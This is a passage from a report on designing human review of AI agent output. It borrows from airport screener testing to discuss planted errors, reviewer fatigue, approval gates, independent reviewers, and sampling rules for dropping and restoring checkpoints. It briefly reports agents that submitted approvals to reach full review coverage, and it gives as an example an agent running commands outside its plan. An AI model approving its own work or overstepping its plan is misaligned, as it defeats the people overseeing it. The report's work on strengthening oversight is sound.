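Becker and colleagues also cite research in which detection rose at airports that adopted fake threats, compared with airports that hadn't. The two groups of airports may have differed in other ways, and the US government classifies its performance data, so outsiders can't easily check the size of the gain.

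Scores on the fakes are a reasonable guide to which screeners are better at finding real objects. In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025) analyzed 1.2 million fake threats shown to 728 screeners at one airport over four years, along with nearly 1,200 covert tests in which people tried to carry prohibited items through the checkpoint. Screeners who caught more fakes did better in the covert tests. But the screeners caught only 79% of the real objects, a smaller share than of the fakes, so a firm shouldn't assume that its reviewers catch genuine errors as often as planted ones.

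Some fakes are easy to spot because they look wrong. Riz à Porta and colleagues had 51 screeners rate 600 images and estimated that 34% of fakes either had a visible flaw, such as a weapon that seemed to pass through a shoe, or showed an unrealistic scenario. Screeners can learn to recognize such images without getting any better at finding real threats.

A firm also needs many planted errors to judge one person. Buser and colleagues found that about 93 fakes per screener were enough for a rough comparison in the first half-year. In the last half-year it took 189, because most screeners scored so highly that it was harder to tell them apart. If the score could send someone to retraining, it took 159 fakes in the first half-year and 324 in the last.

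Suppose a reviewer handles 50 AI outputs a day and the firm plants one error among them. If the reviewer catches 80 of the 100 errors planted over 100 working days, the estimated catch rate of 80% still has a margin of error of about eight percentage points either way. A team of ten gets through 100 planted errors in two weeks, so the firm can learn the team's catch rate long before any individual's. At six minutes each and $40 an hour, reviewing 100 planted errors costs $400. Somebody also has to write realistic errors and make sure that none of them takes effect.

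A testing program can lapse without anyone deciding to end it. *Aviation Security*, a 2016 Government Accountability Office (GAO) audit of the US Transportation Security Administration (TSA), found that the fake threats had been off for long periods on some new X-ray machines because of software problems. In fiscal year 2013, nearly 14% of airports submitted no results, and the TSA had no process for checking whether every airport had reported. GAO now lists its recommendation to collect complete results as implemented.

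Planted errors also overstate how well review works if the firm puts them only in work that reaches a reviewer. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) puts the share of AI agent activity that reaches dedicated human safety review below 0.01%. It proposes planting flaws across all agent activity and counting those that both automated monitors and people miss. If monitors pass 30% of planted flaws to reviewers and reviewers catch 80% of those, the whole system catches only 24%. The paper also proposes measuring the time from an agent's action to the repair, since a flaw found after three weeks may already have done its damage.

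### Limits on workload and rotation

EU rules allow airport screeners to inspect X-ray images for up to 20 minutes at a time. *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints*, a thesis, notes that researchers know little about how performance changes over time, so the limit seems to rest partly on caution. CASRA (2018), a Swiss security research center, describes one study in which, under a high workload, the catch rate began to fall after ten minutes, by 2% at first and then faster. It also reports that breaks help people recover in many kinds of attention tasks.

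There is no established equivalent for people who review AI output. A firm could estimate one by planting errors at random points in reviewers' shifts and seeing when the catch rate drops.

A limit on items per reviewer works only if the firm changes something else when a reviewer reaches it. Reid and colleagues recommend slowing the system down, pausing less important agents or adding reviewers. If 45 changes a day arrive for a reviewer who may check only 30, the backlog grows by 75 in a five-day week, and somebody will soon want to raise the limit. At 12 minutes a change, reviewing the extra 15 takes three more hours a day.

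The screeners in Buser and colleagues' study changed positions about every 20 minutes, which gave them a rest from the monitor. *Habituation at the Gate* recommends rotating code reviewers for a different reason, so that nobody reviews too large a share of agents' pull requests, but it didn't test whether rotation keeps reviewers alert. Rotation can also assign code to people who know it less well, which is a risk because experience helps people resist wrong suggestions. Rotating reviewers among a few systems that they all know well would reduce that risk.

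Mitchell and colleagues also suggest rotating people between AI-assisted and unassisted versions of the same task, so they keep the skills they need to judge the AI's work. Reid and colleagues similarly suggest reserving some decisions for people. If a firm's staff did 5% of its 1,000 monthly cases by hand, at half an hour each, the work would take 25 hours a month and cost $1,000 at $40 an hour, or an average of $1 across all cases. That is cheap if it keeps reviewers competent, but neither group tested whether 5% is enough practice.

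### Fewer gates and whole plans

A firm can save reviewers' attention by requiring approval only for actions that are hard or impossible to undo. Reid and colleagues propose letting automated rules handle low-risk, reversible actions and sending people the ones that are irreversible, unfamiliar or likely to affect outsiders. In Anthropic's sample of agent actions, 0.8% looked irreversible, so requiring approval only for those would stop an agent about eight times in 1,000 actions. The firm can lower that number by making more actions reversible, for example by keeping deleted files for 30 days.

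The main burden is deciding which actions need a human check and keeping the list up to date. If the rules wrongly classify an action as harmless, it goes ahead without one.

The best field evidence for concentrating reviewers' attention in this way comes from MASAI, the Swedish breast screening trial, but the trial still had at least one person read every case. For agents' actions, the argument that more human checkpoints can make a system less safe still depends on simulations of reviewer fatigue, such as the one in *Oversight Has a Capacity*.

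Reviewing a plan replaces dozens of small decisions with one larger one. Users reject plans much more often than single actions, but apparently no one has published a test of how many people notice dangerous steps planted in a plan. Reviewers may also adopt the agent's approach without realizing it, like the analysts who chose the agent's randomly assigned option 86% of the time. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that reviewers record their own view before they see the agent's. This takes a few minutes and leaves a record for later audits.

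Somebody also has to check that the agent followed the plan. Mitchell and colleagues propose comparing the agent's summary of its work with the raw log of its actions, and showing the reviewer related changes together once a unit of work is complete. A firm could also have software stop the agent when it does something the plan didn't mention. For instance, if the plan was to correct a date format, the software would stop the agent if it ran a command that changes who can read the payroll.

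### Reviewers who don't gain from approval

Someone who asks an agent for work usually wants it finished, which makes rejecting the result harder. Mitchell and colleagues therefore recommend choosing reviewers who don't benefit from approval and dropping output targets that discourage careful checking. The software company that told its engineers to double their merged pull requests added an output target instead.

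An independent reviewer has to learn what the requester already knows. If that adds six minutes to each of 100 daily changes, the firm needs another ten hours of review a day. A three-person startup may have nobody independent to ask. Independence can also make a reviewer too strict, because someone who takes the blame for bad approvals but not for delays has a reason to refuse sound work. The firm should count wrong refusals as well as missed errors.

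The TSA's covert tests of airport screeners provide indirect evidence that independence matters. Local staff normally ran these tests, but in 2015 a contractor ran the same type at 40 airports, and screeners did worse than in the earlier local tests. Officials suspected that screeners had recognized some of the local testers. The gap later narrowed, which the TSA attributed to better communication with the airports about the contractor's findings. The comparison is about who tests the reviewers, and it suggests that managers who plant errors for their own teams may overestimate how well those teams catch errors.

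### Targets for coverage and depth

A coverage target is easy to monitor but also easy to meet without much review. The fintech startup preparing for an audit reached 100% coverage partly through approvals that agents had submitted.

Depth targets are meant to measure what the reviewer did. Reid and colleagues would track time per item and how often reviewers overrule the system. Mitchell and colleagues would track whether reviewers ask for more information when the stakes rise, and *Habituation at the Gate* suggests a second look at long unbroken runs of approvals. None of these papers tests whether such targets improve review. A minimum review time is especially weak because a reviewer can open an item and do something else. Becker and colleagues also cite an experiment in which making people wait before answering did not stop them from missing the rare items they were meant to find.

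Reviewers' explanations of what they approved are harder to fake. Reid and colleagues suggest sampling completed workflows and asking reviewers to reconstruct what happened, what evidence the agents used and where somebody could have intervened. Unlike a catch rate, this works even when the sample contains no errors. Twenty reconstructions a month, at half an hour each, take ten hours of reviewers' time, plus the time to mark them.

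### Which designs have field evidence

The table separates evidence from real workplaces from what remains a proposal for AI review.

| Design | Evidence from the field | Still untested for AI review |
|---|---|---|
| Seeded errors | Higher detection at airports that adopted fake threats; scores predict covert-test results | Routine use with people who review AI output |
| Workload limits | Screeners' catch rate fell after ten minutes of heavy work | Any particular limit on items or hours |
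| Rotation | Airports use it, but its separate effect is unclear | Rotating code reviewers |
| Fewer gates | MASAI, with one human reader kept for every case | Gates only for irreversible actions |
| Plan review | Users reject more plans than single actions | Whether reviewers catch dangerous plans |
| Independent reviewers | Outside testers got worse results than local ones at US airports | Whether independent reviewers catch more errors |
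| Coverage and depth targets | One startup reached full coverage, partly through approvals that agents submitted | Whether depth targets make review more careful |

### When friction makes people switch checks off

People often turn off checks that slow them down. OpenAI's researchers argue this about permission prompts, and Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge early evidence that users dislike systems that curb their overreliance on AI. A strict check can therefore stop fewer errors than a milder one. If reviewers catch 80% of errors under a strict check but half of users switch it off, it stops about 40% of all errors. If they catch 60% under a milder check and a tenth of users switch it off, it stops 54%.

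Review gates should interrupt people sparingly. Staff have much less reason to look for a way around a gate that interrupts them eight times in 1,000 actions than one that interrupts them at every command. Administrators can lock the few gates that protect customers' data and track how many people switch off the rest. If that number rises, the tool is probably interrupting too often. If administrators lock every gate, frustrated staff may move to tools that the firm doesn't control.

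Breaks, rotation, audits and planted errors add little friction for the person using the agent and mostly take up the employer's time. Mitchell and colleagues point out that these measures remain effective even as a reviewer's judgment gets worse, because they don't depend on it. People don't always resent being tested. In research that Becker and colleagues cite, baggage screeners reported that the fake threats made their work more engaging.

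### How much a clean sample proves

A firm that wants to stop reviewing everything needs to know how many errors it would let through. If a reviewer who catches every error finds none in *n* randomly chosen cases, the 95% upper bound on the error rate is 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), or roughly 3/*n*. The bound is about 1.2% after 250 clean cases and 0.1% after about 3,000.

Reviewers miss some errors, so the firm has to divide the upper bound on the error rate by their catch rate. If reviewers catch 60% of errors, 250 apparently clean cases show only that the error rate is below about 2%, and showing that it is below 0.1% takes 5,000 such cases. Anthropic measured a catch rate of 13.6% for dangerous commands. At that rate, 250 apparently clean cases are consistent with an error rate of almost 9%.

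Suppose a firm reviews a random 5% of 10,000 outputs, 1% of which are wrong. About five of the 100 errors reach the reviewer, and the other 95 go out unreviewed. A reviewer who catches 60% of errors will find about three of the five, but one who catches 13.6% will find none about half the time. When that happens, a firm that trusts the reviewer will conclude from 500 apparently clean cases that the error rate is below 0.6%, when it is really 1%.

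The same 500 reviews can catch more errors if the firm knows which outputs are riskier and reviews more of them. Suppose 1,000 of the outputs are of a riskier type and contain 60 of the errors. If the firm reviews 400 of those and 100 of the remaining 9,000, the reviewer will see about 24 errors instead of five. The firm should still choose cases at random within each group, because otherwise it can't estimate the overall error rate or tell when the supposedly safe group has become dangerous.

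### A rule for removing a checkpoint and bringing it back

A firm should agree on the conditions for dropping a checkpoint before anyone is under pressure to drop it. Utah's phases for Doctronic show how to schedule a reduction in review, but they include no minimum scores. The firm in the earlier example handles 20,000 cases a month, pays $5 for each review and breaks even at an error rate of 0.42%. A stricter rule for that firm could work as follows.

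The firm starts by planting 100 errors. If its reviewers catch 60, their true catch rate could plausibly be as low as 50%, so the firm should use that figure. The reviewers must then find no errors in about 1,440 random cases, twice as many as perfect reviewers would need to check. A test that allows one error needs about 2,280. The firm has to fix the sample size in advance, because it may eventually pass by luck if it keeps adding cases until the result looks good. These reviews cost little extra while the checkpoint is still running. Whatever the result, the firm should keep the checkpoint for irreversible actions, since a sample this size can easily miss a rare disaster.

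Someone who doesn't gain from the time saved, such as the head of risk, should decide whether the firm can skip review. That permission should expire after about six months unless the same person renews it. It should end immediately if the firm changes the AI or gives it a new kind of case, because the old evidence for skipping review no longer applies.

After removing the checkpoint, the firm keeps reviewing a random 5% of cases, including some planted errors. These 1,000 reviews a month cost $5,000, compared with $100,000 for full review. If the true error rate stays at 0.3% and reviewers catch 60% of errors, they will find about two real errors a month. Suppose the firm restores full review whenever they find five or more real errors in a month. This will cause a false alarm in about 4% of months. If the error rate jumps to 1.5%, there is about a 95% chance that the firm will restore full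 review in the first month. If the rate rises only to 0.6%, reviewers will find five or more in only about 29% of months, so the firm should also watch the total over several months.

Firms should also bring review back after other events, such as a single severe error, a clear drop in the catch rate for planted errors, or a month in which nobody did the sampling. The missed month matters because fake threats stayed switched off for a long time at some US airports.

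Restoring full review of 20,000 cases a month, at six minutes each, takes 2,000 hours, or about 16 reviewers doing six hours of careful review a day. The 5% sample needs less than one full-time reviewer. If the firm has let the other reviewers go, it can't restore full review within a week, and its only quick option is to cut the AI's volume. One full-time reviewer can check about 1,260 cases a month, so the firm has to decide in advance which of the other 18,740 will wait, go to staff to handle by hand, or stop altogether.
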